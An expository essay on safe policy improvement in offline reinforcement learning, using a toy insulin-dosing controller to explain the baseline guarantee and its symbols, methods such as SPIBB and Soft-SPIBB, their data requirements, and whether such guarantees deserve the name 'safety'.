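# Whether no-worse-than-baseline guarantees amount to safety

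## What does a no-worse-than-baseline guarantee say?

Reinforcement learning is machine learning for sequences of decisions. A program acts, observes the result, receives a numerical score, and adjusts its rule for acting to raise its total score. Many such programs learn by trial and error in a game or a simulator. A hospital or a factory usually cannot let a program experiment on its patients or machines, but it often has years of records from whatever rule it already follows. Offline reinforcement learning means trying to learn a better rule from those records alone.

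A rule learned in this way is untested and may turn out worse than the one it replaces. Safe policy improvement (SPI) is a family of methods that guarantee that, with high probability, the new rule will score on average at least about as well as the old one.

### A controller and its logs

Insulin dosing makes a plain case, and Brunskill (2018), in *Lecture 12*, of a Stanford course on reinforcement learning, uses it as an example. A controller computes each injection from a short formula:

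injection = (blood glucose − target) / CF + meal size / CR

CF, the correction factor, is the drop in blood glucose that one unit of insulin causes. CR, the carbohydrate ratio, is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit covers. If the reading is 60 points above target and the meal contains 60 grams of carbohydrate, a CF of 30 and a CR of 15 give a dose of 60/30 + 60/15 = 6 units. Too little insulin leaves the patient's blood sugar high, and too much can make it dangerously low. The right values of CF and CR differ from patient to patient, and the controller's logs contain some evidence about which values would suit this patient better.

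The situation at a given moment is called the *state*, which includes the glucose reading, the meal, and anything else that affects what happens next. The dose is the *action*. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The dosing formula is a policy that puts all the probability on one dose in each state. The *reward* is the number that scores each step. Suppose the designers give 0 for every hour in which glucose stays within the target range and −1 for every hour outside it.

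One day of operation is then an episode, and the ordered record of its states, actions and rewards is a *trajectory*. The *return* is the total reward in the episode. "Measured return" means the same thing but emphasizes that the total includes only what the reward records. Researchers usually discount later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) uses γ = 0.95 in its experiments, so a reward fourteen steps away counts for about half. The *performance* of a policy, written ρ, is its expected return, which is the average return over all the episodes that might occur under it, weighted by their probabilities. If the present controller leaves the patient outside the range for six hours on an average day, its performance, without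 discounting, is −6.

The standard mathematical model for this is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on what came before. For example, insulin injected two hours ago is still acting now, so the state would have to include recent doses as well as the current glucose reading. Thomas's dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015), which gave the field much of its vocabulary, uses a more general model in which the program observes only part of the state. He chose this model because people often force real problems into MDP form, and an analysis confined to MDPs would miss the resulting error.

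The logs form a fixed dataset of trajectories. The *behaviour policy* is the policy that produced them, and the *baseline policy* is the existing policy that the new one has to match. For the insulin controller the two are the same, and Laroche and colleagues set up the problem that way. But they can differ. In a simulated advertising experiment, Thomas took 90% of the data from the policy then in use, which was the baseline, and the other 10% from a policy that chose between two groups of advertisements at random.

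### The statement and its symbols

Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the SPI requirement in a form that recurs across the literature:

Pr( ρ(new) ≥ ρ(baseline) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ

Both performances are defined in the true environment. The learner can only estimate that environment from the data, so the statement must include a probability.

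The symbol ζ (zeta) is the loss of performance that the guarantee still permits. Galesloot and colleagues note that, because of this slack, the new policy may not improve on the baseline. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) calls ζ an "admissible performance loss". With ζ = 0.5 in the insulin case, a controller that averages 6.5 hours a day outside the range satisfies the inner inequality, and so does one that averages two hours. Verbal summaries tend to be stronger than the formula. The abstract of the same paper describes a new policy that "reliably outperforms" the behaviour policy, which a policy at −6.5 does not do. Engelen and colleagues explain that researchers often calculate ζ rather than choose it, after fixing δ and the number of times an action must appear in the data before the method may depart from the baseline.

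The sign convention for ζ also differs between papers. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) uses ζ for a guaranteed gain over the baseline, so a larger ζ is better there, whereas in most other papers it is worse.

The failure probability δ (delta) is the permitted probability, over the random draw of the dataset, that the new policy falls short by more than ζ. In Brunskill's slides, the data are a random variable, and so is the policy computed from them. Another month of logs from the same patient and controller would have contained different meals and readings, and would have led to a different new policy. With δ = 0.05, the probability of drawing a month that leads to a policy below the permitted level must be at most one in twenty. This is not the probability that a patient has a bad day. ρ already averages over the good and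 bad days under a given policy, and δ has no bearing on how they are spread.

Thomas points out that δ is easy to misread. His definition allows an algorithm to report "No Solution Found" instead of returning a policy, and requires only that the probability of returning a policy below the required level stay under δ. With δ at 5%, an algorithm that declines 96 times in 100 and otherwise returns something terrible meets the definition, although every policy it returns is bad. The 95% confidence therefore applies to the whole procedure, including refusals, and not to the particular policy returned.

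Laroche and colleagues start from a criterion in which the dataset is fixed and the environment is uncertain, so the probability ranges over the MDPs that remain plausible given the data. Statisticians call this a Bayesian statement, and they call a statement about repeated draws of the dataset a frequentist one. The formula looks the same, but δ is a degree of belief about the environment on the Bayesian reading and a long-run failure rate on the frequentist reading, which Thomas and Brunskill use.

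### What "safe" means to different researchers

Petrik and colleagues define a safe policy as one "guaranteed to perform at least as well as a given baseline strategy". Their formal definition uses neither ζ nor δ and requires ρ(new) ≥ ρ(baseline) outright, assuming that the true environment lies within known error bounds around the estimated one. Brunskill calls an algorithm safe if the chance that it replaces the current policy with a worse one is at most δ. Thomas argues for the same usage with the example of a sometimes fatal disease that doctors already treat according to some policy. In his view, a new treatment policy deserves the word "safe" only when there is a high-confidence guarantee that it matches or beats theirs, and such a guarantee is enough.

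All of these definitions are comparative, but Thomas and Brunskill also let the user set a minimum to replace the baseline's performance. The guarantee then becomes a lower bound on average return, though it still covers only return.

Thomas acknowledges "many other notions of safety", and Laroche and colleagues call safety "an overloaded term". They distinguish their own concern, uncertainty about the environment's true probabilities, from three others: the randomness of outcomes that remains even when those probabilities are known, the ability to interrupt a running system, and exploration in hazardous surroundings. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates safety during training from the safety of the finished policy, and notes that papers on safe reinforcement learning solve different problems.

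Two of the rival meanings matter most for what follows. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out seven ways of writing a safety constraint. One of the most popular keeps a *cost* separate from the reward and caps its expected total:

E[ total cost in an episode ] ≤ ξ

Here ξ is a threshold that somebody has to choose. For the insulin controller the cost might be one unit for each hour at a dangerously low glucose level, with a cap of 0.1 hours a day on average. Another formulation lists forbidden states and caps the probability of ever entering one:

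Pr( the process enters a forbidden state at any step ) ≤ ξ

Wachi and colleagues show that the probability of ever entering a forbidden state is at most the expected number of steps spent in forbidden states, so a tight enough cap on the expected count also caps the probability. A cap on the probability does not in general cap the expected count, and Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the two formulations are not equivalent. For example, one hypothetical controller produces ten dangerous hours on one day in a hundred, and another produces one dangerous hour on one day in ten. Both average 0.1 dangerous hours a day, so both meet a cap of 0.1 on the expected daily count. If the rule is instead that no more than 5% of days may contain a dangerous hour, the first controller passes and the second fails.

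Both constraints are absolute safety requirements, meaning limits on harm set without reference to any existing policy. A controller can meet such a limit while failing the SPI condition, or the other way round. Suppose the present controller is the baseline and produces a dangerously low reading on one day in ten. An exact copy of it satisfies the SPI inequality even at ζ = 0 but breaks the 5% rule. A controller that never lets glucose fall low, but leaves it too high for twelve hours a day, meets the 5% rule but falls far short of a baseline at −6.

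Even researchers who work on SPI disagree about what to call a safety guarantee. Galesloot and colleagues say SPI provides a *performance* guarantee. They reserve "safety guarantee" for a limit on the probability of reaching listed unsafe states. They enforce this limit with a shield, a filter that removes actions whose risk exceeds a threshold.

### From "no worse on average" to "safe"

Petrik, Thomas and Brunskill define "safe" as "no worse than the baseline", so within their work a policy that meets the condition is safe by definition and there is nothing further to prove. A doctor or a regulator who hears that a controller is safe will take the word in its ordinary sense, as meaning roughly that the controller will not do unacceptable harm. To get from the technical sense to the ordinary one takes an argument, which can be put as follows:

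Premise 1: The statistical statement is true where the policy is deployed.

Premise 2: Average return is the right thing to compare.

Premise 3: The measured return covers the harms that matter.

Premise 4: The baseline's conduct is acceptable.

Conclusion: The new policy is safe.

The mathematics of SPI bears directly only on Premise 1, and even there, applying a theorem about a model to a patient requires assuming that the model fits the patient. Thomas assumes, among other things, that the environment stays the same from one episode to the next. His examples of changed environments are a robot whose joints have worn since the engineers collected the data and a bacterium that has become resistant to a drug. For the insulin controller, Premise 1 requires that the patient's body and habits next month resemble those in the logs.

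Premise 2 concerns ranking policies by a single average. Brunskill's lecture gives a deliberately extreme example. One policy has a one-in-a-million chance of a reward of a billion and otherwise gets nothing, so its average is about 1,000. Another gets either 999 or 1,000 with equal probability, so its average is 999.5. Comparing performance puts the first policy slightly ahead, and accepting Premise 2 means accepting that this ranking should decide between them.

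The choice of what to average is a separate matter. The reward assumed above scores an hour of low blood sugar the same as an hour of high blood sugar, and it doesn't include how the patient feels. Premise 3 is that a given reward includes everything important and gives each thing it includes the right weight. Thomas notes that a formal definition of "good" might produce an "improved" policy that behaves less desirably, but he treats this as part of a different notion of safety from his own.

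Premise 4 is needed because the guarantee is only a comparison, and a policy no worse than a bad one may itself be bad. Galesloot and colleagues state the premise explicitly when they describe the baseline in SPI as "assumed to be safe". When ζ is greater than zero, performance that falls short of the baseline's by ζ must also be acceptable. For the insulin controller, that means accepting six and a half hours a day outside the range, compared with the baseline's six.

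## How is the guarantee produced, and how much data does it need?

Premise 1, that the statistical statement is true, depends on a theorem that requires data. Researchers produce the guarantee in two main ways. They can learn a new policy by any method and then test it statistically on data they didn't use for learning. Or they can restrict the learning so that the new policy departs from the baseline only where the logs contain enough evidence.

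Either way, the logs must contain some variety in dosing. The insulin formula always gives the same dose in the same state, so its logs contain no evidence of what another dose would have done. From here on, we assume the controller sometimes gives a little more or less than the formula's dose, with known probabilities.

### Testing one candidate on held-back data

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) develops a method based on testing. The user supplies a minimum performance, ρ₋, and a failure probability, δ, and the method returns either a policy or "No Solution Found".

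The method begins by splitting the logged trajectories, using one fifth to find a candidate policy and four fifths to test it. A search through thousands of policies will usually turn up one that looks good on the search data by luck, and a test on the same data would be biased by the same luck. Testing several candidates on the held-back data also makes it more likely that a bad policy passes. If each test wrongly passes a bad policy with probability δ, two tests will pass at least one with probability up to 2δ. Thomas and colleagues therefore run only one test, on a single candidate.

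They choose the policy with the highest predicted performance among those they expect to pass. With few trajectories, this search tends to pick policies that then fail, so they also tried limiting it to mixtures of the old policy and a new one. In an equal mixture, an action that had probability 0.4 under the old policy can end up with any probability between 0.2 and 0.7. They set the proportions of the mixture by cross-validation, repeatedly learning on one part of the search data and checking on the rest.

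The test has to estimate how the candidate would perform from a record of what happened under a different policy. *Importance weighting* does this by giving each logged trajectory a weight:

weight = product, over all steps, of π_new(action | state) / π_old(action | state)

Here π(action | state) is the probability that a policy gives an action in a state, so the weight is a likelihood ratio. Suppose the old controller gave a certain dose with probability 0.5 and the candidate would give it with probability 0.8, a ratio of 1.6. If this happened at all three meals in a day, that day's return is multiplied by 1.6³, or about 4.1. The patient's glucose responds to a given dose in the same way whichever policy chose it, so the probabilities of those responses cancel out of the ratio and the method needs no model of the patient. If the old controller had some chance of giving every dose the candidate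 might give, the weighted returns average out to the candidate's true performance. If it had no chance of giving some of those doses, the estimate tends to be too low, which errs on the side of caution.

The estimate can be very noisy because the ratios multiply. If a day has thirty decisions instead of three, a ratio of 1.6 at each decision gives that day a weight of more than a million, and that day can outweigh the rest of the data.

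The next step allows for this noise. Thomas and colleagues rescale returns to run from 0 to 1. For the insulin controller, 0 could mean 24 hours outside the target range and 1 could mean none, which puts the baseline's six hours at 0.75. They then cap every weighted return at some value c, which can only lower the average, and compute

lower bound = m − 7c·ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) − s·√(2·ln(2/δ) / n)

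where n is the number of trajectories, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the capped, weighted returns. A twentieth of the test data goes to choosing c. The first subtraction allows for rare large values, and the second for ordinary scatter. With probability at least 1 − δ, the candidate's true performance is above the result.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 1,000 days of logs. The search and the choice of c use 240 of them, leaving 760 for the bound. The mean is 0.85, the standard deviation 0.9, the cap 5 and δ 0.05. The two subtractions are about 0.057 and 0.089, so the lower bound is about 0.70. The candidate looks much better than the baseline (3.6 hours a day outside the range instead of six), but the method rejects it because 0.70 is below the baseline's 0.75. With 4,000 days of logs, which would take a single patient about eleven years to collect, and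 the same mean and standard deviation, the bound rises to about 0.79 and the candidate passes.

The test takes the baseline into account only through ρ₋, so the result is safe policy improvement only if the user sets ρ₋ to the baseline's performance, or to that performance minus the slack ζ. If a hospital's current policy performs above 0.6, setting ρ₋ to 0.6 could lead the hospital to accept a worse policy. Thomas and colleagues set ρ₋ in their experiments to an estimate of the initial policy's performance. The test treats that estimate as exact, so δ does not include the chance that it is wrong.

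The capped bound above makes no assumption about the shape of the returns' distribution, but it needs more data as a result. Thomas and colleagues also tried a t-test, which treats the average as normally distributed, and a bootstrap, which draws 2,000 new samples from the existing one to see how much the average varies. They called the method "semi-safe" when it used either of these, because the assumptions are reasonable but usually false. They compared the three on samples from a skewed distribution, allowing each an error rate of 5%. The capped bound made no errors in 100,000 trials, so it was far more cautious than necessary, while the bootstrap's error rate stayed close to 5%.

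In Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, the capped bound never allowed a change of policy with 50 trajectories. It allowed an improvement with 900, or with 400 when cross-validation guided the search. Somebody might have that much data. But these amounts are enough because the method tests only one policy, whose returns it can reweight directly, and it would need more if the episodes were long or the candidate were very different from the old policy.

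### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

Petrik and colleagues object that a test of this kind accepts or rejects a new rule as a whole. If the logs cover mornings well but nights badly, a new rule that works well in the mornings may fail the test because nobody can tell how well it works at night. It would be better to use the new rule in the mornings and keep the old one at night.

Their own proposal, *robust baseline regret*, starts by estimating from the logs how likely each next state is after each action, with a margin of error for each estimate. Every MDP within those margins counts as a plausible model. They then look for the policy whose smallest advantage over the baseline, across all plausible models, is largest. Each comparison evaluates both policies in the same model. The more usual test compares the new policy's worst case with the baseline's best case, so a baseline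 can fail it against itself. In one of their examples, the baseline earns 2 in one plausible model and 1 in the other, so its worst case falls below its best. In the same example, one alternative action beats the baseline by 1 in the first model and matches it in the second, and another action does the reverse. Tossing a coin between them guarantees an average gain of one half, while either action alone guarantees no gain. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently as the number of states grows. Petrik and colleagues offer an approximation that assumes no error in the estimated transitions under the baseline's own actions, but Laroche and colleagues consider that assumption hazardous.

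Laroche and colleagues' SPIBB (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping) replaces the hard optimization with a simple rule. The algorithm counts how many times each action occurs in each state. Where the count is below a threshold N, the new policy copies the baseline's probability for that action. The algorithm can redistribute the remaining probability among the actions with enough data.

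In this example, one state has three actions, N is 50, and most of the logs come from an older policy that seldom took action C. That is why C has so few entries even though its baseline probability is 0.2. An action's estimated value is the return the fitted model predicts if the policy takes that action now and then continues as usual.

| Action | Baseline probability | Count | Estimated value | New probability |
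|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 400 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 350 | 7 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.2 | 6 | 20 | 0.2 |

C looks by far the best, but the estimate rests on only six visits, so its probability stays at 0.2. The other 0.8 goes to B, the better of the two well-observed actions. In this state, the baseline's estimated value is 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.2 × 20 = 8.6, and the new policy's is 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 20 = 9.6.

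Now suppose that the estimate for C is badly wrong and its true value is −30. The baseline is then worth −1.4 and the new policy −0.4. Both are much worse than anyone thought, but the new policy is still ahead by exactly 1, because both take C equally often. An ordinary learner that trusted the estimates would have put all its probability on C and got −30. Dropping C altogether would be a mistake if the 20 was right after all, since B alone is worth 7 and the baseline 8.6. Copying the baseline's probability protects the comparison in both cases. (This treats the values of later states as fixed. The full algorithm makes the change in every state, recomputes the values, and repeats until the policy settles.)

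Copying has a drawback when the baseline is already good. Laroche and colleagues point out that rarely seen actions are often ones the old policy took only to explore, and SPIBB keeps taking them. They also tried a variant that may lower the probability of a rare action but never raise it. If C's estimated value from the six visits had been 1 instead of 20, the variant would have dropped C, while standard SPIBB would have kept its probability at 0.2. The variant did better in their benchmarks, but it has no proof.

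### The price of the SPIBB bound

For standard SPIBB there is a proof. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy falls short of the baseline by no more than

ζ = 4·V_max / (1 − γ) × √( (2/N) × ln( 2·|S|·|A|·2^|S| / δ ) )

V_max is the largest absolute value that a policy's expected return can take, |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. The factor 2^|S| is there because the proof has to control the error in a whole distribution over next states, and it does so by considering every possible set of them. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, give a version that also subtracts the gain that the fitted model predicts, so a large predicted gain reduces the permitted loss. Nobody knows that gain before running the algorithm. To plan how much data to collect, one leaves it out and solves for N:

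N = 32·V_max² / (ζ²·(1 − γ)²) × ln( 2·|S|·|A|·2^|S| / δ )

*Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) gives figures for this on a small benchmark called Wet Chicken. A boat drifts on a river, represented as a five-by-five grid with a waterfall at one end. The reward is higher nearer the waterfall, but a boat that goes over starts again from the far end. Each of the 25 squares is a state, and there are five actions: drift, paddle back gently, paddle back hard, go left and go right. The baseline heads for the middle of the river and tries to stay there, with some random actions mixed in so that the logs contain more than one action per state. In the version used to check the guarantees, the baseline's performance is 29.5, compared with 20.7 for choosing actions at random and 43.1 for the best possible policy.

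They allow a generous slack of 8. This puts the floor at 21.5, so a policy could lose nine tenths of the baseline's advantage over random paddling and still meet the guarantee. With V_max = 20, γ = 0.95 and ζ = 8, the first factor in the formula is 80,000. With δ = 0.05, the logarithm is about 25.8. Their product, about 2.07 million, is the number of times an action must appear in a given state before SPIBB may change its probability there.

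Scholl and colleagues print a slightly lower figure, 1,832,114. The formula gives that number for δ = 0.95, which would be a guarantee with 5% confidence, so they appear to have entered 0.95 instead of 0.05. Correcting this doesn't change their conclusion. On a grid with 125 state-action pairs, SPIBB needs about two million visits to a pair before it can change the policy there. They left it out of their test of the guarantees because it would have returned the baseline. Tightening the slack ζ from 8 to 1 multiplies the required number of visits by 64.

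When Scholl and colleagues tuned SPIBB for performance instead, the best threshold on Wet Chicken was N = 7. At that threshold, the bound on the loss is about 4,300. Returns in Wet Chicken lie between 0 and 80, so no policy can lose more than 80, and the guarantee is true of every policy. SPIBB with N = 7 may well be a sensible algorithm, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments.

This weakens the support for Premise 1. The statement "with 95% probability, no more than ζ worse" may be correct, but a user who is told only the 95% will not learn that ζ is larger than any possible loss.

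### A proof that failed, and its repair

The threshold in SPIBB is abrupt. At 49 visits the probability may not move at all, and at 50 it may move all the way. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, proposed a gradual version, Soft-SPIBB. Each state gets an error budget ε, and the new policy must satisfy

sum over actions of e(s, a) × |π_new(a | s) − π_old(a | s)| ≤ ε

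where e(s, a) is the margin of error for action a in state s and shrinks as 1/√(number of visits). A change in the probability of a rarely seen action uses up a lot of the budget, and a change in the probability of a common one uses little.

Nadjahi and colleagues described the method as provably safe. Their main proof assumes that, along a trajectory, the expected margin of error at the next step is at most κ times the margin at the present step, where κ is smaller than 1/γ. With γ = 0.95, that allows an increase of about 5% per step.

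Scholl and colleagues show that this assumption fails in a very simple case. Suppose a state has one action, which leads with equal probability to either of two end states. If the logs contain 100 visits to the first state, each end state gets about 50. The margin of error is proportional to 1/√visits, so it is about √2 ≈ 1.41 times larger at the next step. An uneven split makes the average margin larger still. With two end states, the assumption fails for every discount factor γ above about 0.71, and with more end states it fails for lower values too. States that lead to several others are common. Scholl and colleagues also looked at randomly generated MDPs like those in the original experiments, and for γ above 0.6 they found no baseline and dataset for which the assumption held everywhere.

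This counterexample refutes the assumption behind Soft-SPIBB's guarantee, which leaves the guarantee without a proof, but nobody has shown that Soft-SPIBB returns bad policies. The counterexample has only one action, so every policy in it is identical to the baseline and none can be worse. In the benchmarks of Scholl and colleagues, the original method did slightly better than the repaired one.

The repair adds a condition. Besides staying within the error budget, the new policy must look at least as good as the baseline in every state, when one scores its actions by the average returns that followed them in the logs. Nadjahi and colleagues had already proved a theorem for policies of roughly this kind, but their algorithms did not enforce the condition, and Scholl and colleagues had to correct the theorem as well. The original took its action values from the fitted model, and the inequality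 used in the proof applies to averages of independent observations. The corrected version uses averages of logged returns, and requires those returns to be independent. The permitted loss is then

ζ = ε·G_max / (1 − γ)

where G_max bounds the return of a single trajectory. For Wet Chicken G_max is 40, so ε = 0.01 gives the same slack of 8 as before.

The user can now fix the slack in advance and get some improvement from any amount of data, though the improvement is often very small. Suppose that two actions in a state have 8,000 visits each, the average per state-action pair in a million steps of Wet Chicken. At 99% confidence, the margin of error for each action is about 0.05. Moving probability p from one action to the other uses 2 × p × 0.05 of a budget of 0.01, so p can be at most about 0.1. Moving all the probability (p = 1) would require roughly 800,000 visits to each action.

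Scholl and colleagues ran two versions of the repaired algorithm on Wet Chicken. One uses Hoeffding's bound to compute the margin of error from the number of visits alone. The other uses Maurer and Pontil's bound, which also accounts for how much the returns varied. They also tested DUIPI, a different method that estimates the standard deviation of each action's value and lowers the value accordingly. For each amount of data, they repeated the experiment 10,000 times and averaged the worst 1% of the results, which can be compared with the baseline's 29.5.

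| Steps in the logs | Repaired, Hoeffding: achieved | Repaired, Maurer–Pontil: achieved | Guaranteed floor for both | DUIPI: achieved | DUIPI: floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 10,000 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 26.5 |
| 50,000 | 30.1 | 30.3 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 28.2 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 21.5 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 21.5 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
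| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 21.5 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

Even the worst runs of the repaired algorithm stayed above the baseline, and none of the 10,000 runs broke its guarantee, although the guarantee allowed 1% of them to. The floor of 21.5 is much too pessimistic here. Raising it to 25.5 by setting ε = 0.005 lowers the Hoeffding version's performance after a million steps from 32.1 to 30.9.

DUIPI looks much better, with a floor that reaches the baseline's level at 100,000 steps and is far above it at 500,000. But it assumes that the estimated values follow a normal distribution, ignores correlations between them, and approximates how errors spread from one state to the next. Its floors also held in this experiment, though they are still conditional on those approximations, much like the t-test and bootstrap bounds of Thomas and colleagues. A user has to choose between a tight floor with extra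 assumptions and a loose one without them.

### How far the requirement has come down

Wienhöft and colleagues attacked the factor 2^|S|. Suppose an action can lead to any of ten next states. Instead of estimating ten probabilities at once, one can ask a chain of yes-or-no questions: did it lead to state 1, and if not, did it lead to state 2, and so on. Each question has only two answers, so the proof no longer has to consider every set of states. The data and the algorithm stay the same, and only the calculation of the guarantee changes. The logarithm in the formula for N becomes

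ln( 8·|S|²·|A|² / δ )

For Wet Chicken, this reduces the requirement from two million to about 1.18 million. The reduction grows with the number of states. Suppose the insulin controller has five possible doses and 1,000 states, formed by dividing glucose readings, recent doses and meal sizes into bands. At δ = 0.05 the old logarithm is about 705 and the new one about 22, so the requirement falls by a factor of more than thirty.

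The data requirement was very high to begin with, though. For a hypothetical problem with 100 states, four actions, V_max = 1 and a slack of 0.1, at 90% confidence, the original formula requires about 100 million visits per state-action pair and the new one about 21 million. Wienhöft and colleagues also have a tighter bound, which has to be solved numerically, but they report that it still requires more than 10 million visits, which they call "infeasible in practice". For their experiments they went back to choosing the threshold N by hand. They then compared thresholds that permit the same loss, and on a 25-state grid their tighter bound let the algorithm start improving on the baseline with about half as much data.

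Engelen and colleagues reduce the data needed even further by using knowledge about the environment. On a slippery floor, the chance of slipping may be the same in every square, and if the designers know this, they can pool the data from all the squares. On a grid problem and a rock-paper-scissors game, pooling cut the data needed by more than two orders of magnitude. They also remove some actions before learning starts, using no data, when an action's best possible result is worse than another action's worst possible result. On two further benchmarks, this cut the data needed by up to two orders of magnitude.

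Pooling adds a risk, because one wrong estimate affects every state that shares it. In some runs the new policy did worse than the old one, and the drops were larger with pooling than without. Engelen and colleagues reply that a higher threshold suppresses the effect, and that every drop was within the permitted loss. The second point is weak because the permitted loss was so large. They set N at 200 by hand, which permitted a loss of about 2,895 in their taxi-driving benchmark. With Wet Chicken's dimensions and the same N, the 2023 formula permits a loss of about thirty times V_max, before subtracting any predicted gain, but no two policies can differ by more than twice V_max. In 2026 Galesloot and colleagues still present SPIBB with a threshold that the user specifies.

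All these versions of SPIBB need a finite list of states and a count for each. *Deep SPI* (2025) extends the theory to *world models*, which are learned simulators that predict rewards and next states. It replaces the counts with the simulator's measured prediction errors, and the permitted loss grows in proportion to those errors and to the average length of an episode. It also gives a formula for how many samples are enough to measure the errors reliably. If the simulator predicts badly, the permitted loss is large even when the errors are measured precisely.

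## Why call such a guarantee safety?

The proven bounds on losses are often larger than any loss that could occur. Researchers still have reasons to want a guarantee of this form and to call it safety, and most of these reasons don't depend on how tight the current bounds are. There is also experimental evidence, though some of it supports the algorithms more than the guarantees.

### Updates that nobody can quickly take back

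A company can monitor a change to its website and undo it the same afternoon, but Laroche and colleagues point out that this is often impossible with a learned policy. Many such policies run on large numbers of separate devices that the maker cannot patch quickly. In crop management or clinical tests, it may take years to find out how well a treatment worked. A bad update could therefore stay in effect for a long time, and Laroche and colleagues warn that it could damage users' trust or do irreversible harm. Suppose a manufacturer sends a new dosing rule to 10,000 insulin controllers, and the rule leaves each patient outside the target range for nine hours a day instead of six. Each week of delay in replacing the rule adds a total of 210,000 hours outside that range.

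This is a good argument for checking a policy before release, but it equally supports other checks, such as testing the manufacturer's new rule against a fixed limit on dangerous readings. The guarantee is also hardest to get in some of the cases where people would most want it, because logs contain few complete outcomes when outcomes take years to appear. Twenty years of records from a field cover only twenty harvests, and in Mountain Car, 50 trajectories were never enough for the capped bound of Thomas and colleagues to allow a change.

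### A fallback that already exists

A cautious learner needs something to do when the evidence is thin, and the baseline provides it. An experiment by Laroche and colleagues shows what can happen without one. A program earns a reward of 1 for crossing a five-by-five grid from one corner to the opposite corner. A robust method, which made no reference to the baseline, looked for the policy with the best worst case across all plausible models. Its policies stayed in the middle of the grid, where the logs were densest and the models least uncertain, and didn't head for the goal. When evidence is thin, SPIBB falls back on the baseline, which at least reached the goal some of the time. The insulin controller needs a similar fallback because the patient needs some dose at every meal, and the old formula's dose has a known record.

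The fallback can be a person instead of a formula. SPIBB needs the baseline's probability for each action, and Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, object that nobody can write down a doctor's behaviour in that form. Their algorithm recommends an action only if the logs contain at least N cases of it in the same or similar states and its average return was at least as good as that of usual practice. Otherwise it outputs "defer" and the doctor decides. They argue that this produces a few changes that a clinician can easily review. On intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure, with N = 50, the algorithm deferred more than 95% of the time. It was the only method in their comparison with a higher estimated performance than the doctors, but the estimate came from stored records, and nobody treated a patient according to the policy.

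A method that always returns the baseline satisfies the SPI definition and needs no data, but it is useless. Real methods can come close to this. Two of the rival methods that Laroche and colleagues compared with SPIBB depend on a safety test, which failed every time in their experiments, though they reported the untested policies' results anyway. Kallus and colleagues (2024), in *CSPI-MT*, say that existing methods return to the baseline "too often" because their tests have too little statistical power. They propose a more powerful test and allow several candidates to be tested.

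Returning the baseline also means losing the benefit of a better policy when one was available. In the example with 1,000 days of insulin logs, a controller failed the test even though it seemed likely to reduce the patient's time outside the range by more than two hours a day. Rejecting a policy is often the right response to weak evidence, but we can learn little about a method from its low rate of bad policies unless we also know how often it finds good ones.

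### What the user does not have to specify

Anyone who writes an absolute safety requirement has to say what counts as harm and how much of it is acceptable. For the insulin controller, this means choosing a dangerous glucose level and a maximum number of hours below it. Experts may disagree about both, and they may choose a limit that no controller can meet. With SPI, the standard is the baseline's performance, so at least one controller, the baseline, already meets it.

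A system that has been in use for years often contains precautions that nobody wrote down. For example, engineers who have since left may have lowered the evening dose after several patients had bad nights. If a new policy must be no worse than the old one, the user may seem to get the benefit of these precautions without listing the harms they prevent.

I think only the first part of this argument, about limits, works. The guarantee covers only what is in the reward. If a larger evening dose gains hours in the target range in the logs, the guarantee permits it, even if the smaller dose was preventing some other harm. Copying the old behaviour would preserve that precaution, but SPIBB copies only where data are scarce, and there may be plenty of data about evenings. Showing that the new policy earns as much return doesn't show whether staying close to old behaviour limits harms that nobody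 measured.

A moral argument also supports calling this guarantee safety. Someone who changes a working system is responsible for the change, and it seems fair to demand that they not make things worse. They can always meet this demand by changing nothing. In Thomas's example of a sometimes fatal disease, a standard of "no deaths" would rule out every available treatment, as well as withholding treatment. It would be strange to call a new treatment policy unsafe because of deaths that no known policy could have prevented.

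But this duty is only a minimum. A builder who replaces a rotten staircase with an equally rotten one has made nothing worse, but nobody would call the new staircase safe. Thomas's example is persuasive because we assume the doctors are already doing about as well as anyone can. Without that assumption, we can use "no worse than before" to decide who is to blame for the harm, but the harm may still be unacceptable.

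### How the methods do in simulation

The practical case for SPI methods is that ordinary offline learning sometimes produces terrible policies. Scholl and colleagues tested this on two benchmarks. The first was the Wet Chicken river, with a baseline that scored 29.8. The second was a set of randomly generated MDPs, each with 50 states and four actions, in which the task is to reach an end state quickly. The baseline there closed about nine tenths of the gap between choosing actions at random and the best possible policy.

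They ran every algorithm 10,000 times on each benchmark and reported the mean performance and the average over the worst 1% of runs. A run is bad when an unlucky dataset leads to a bad policy. "Ordinary" learning means fitting a model to the logs and choosing the policy that performs best in that model.

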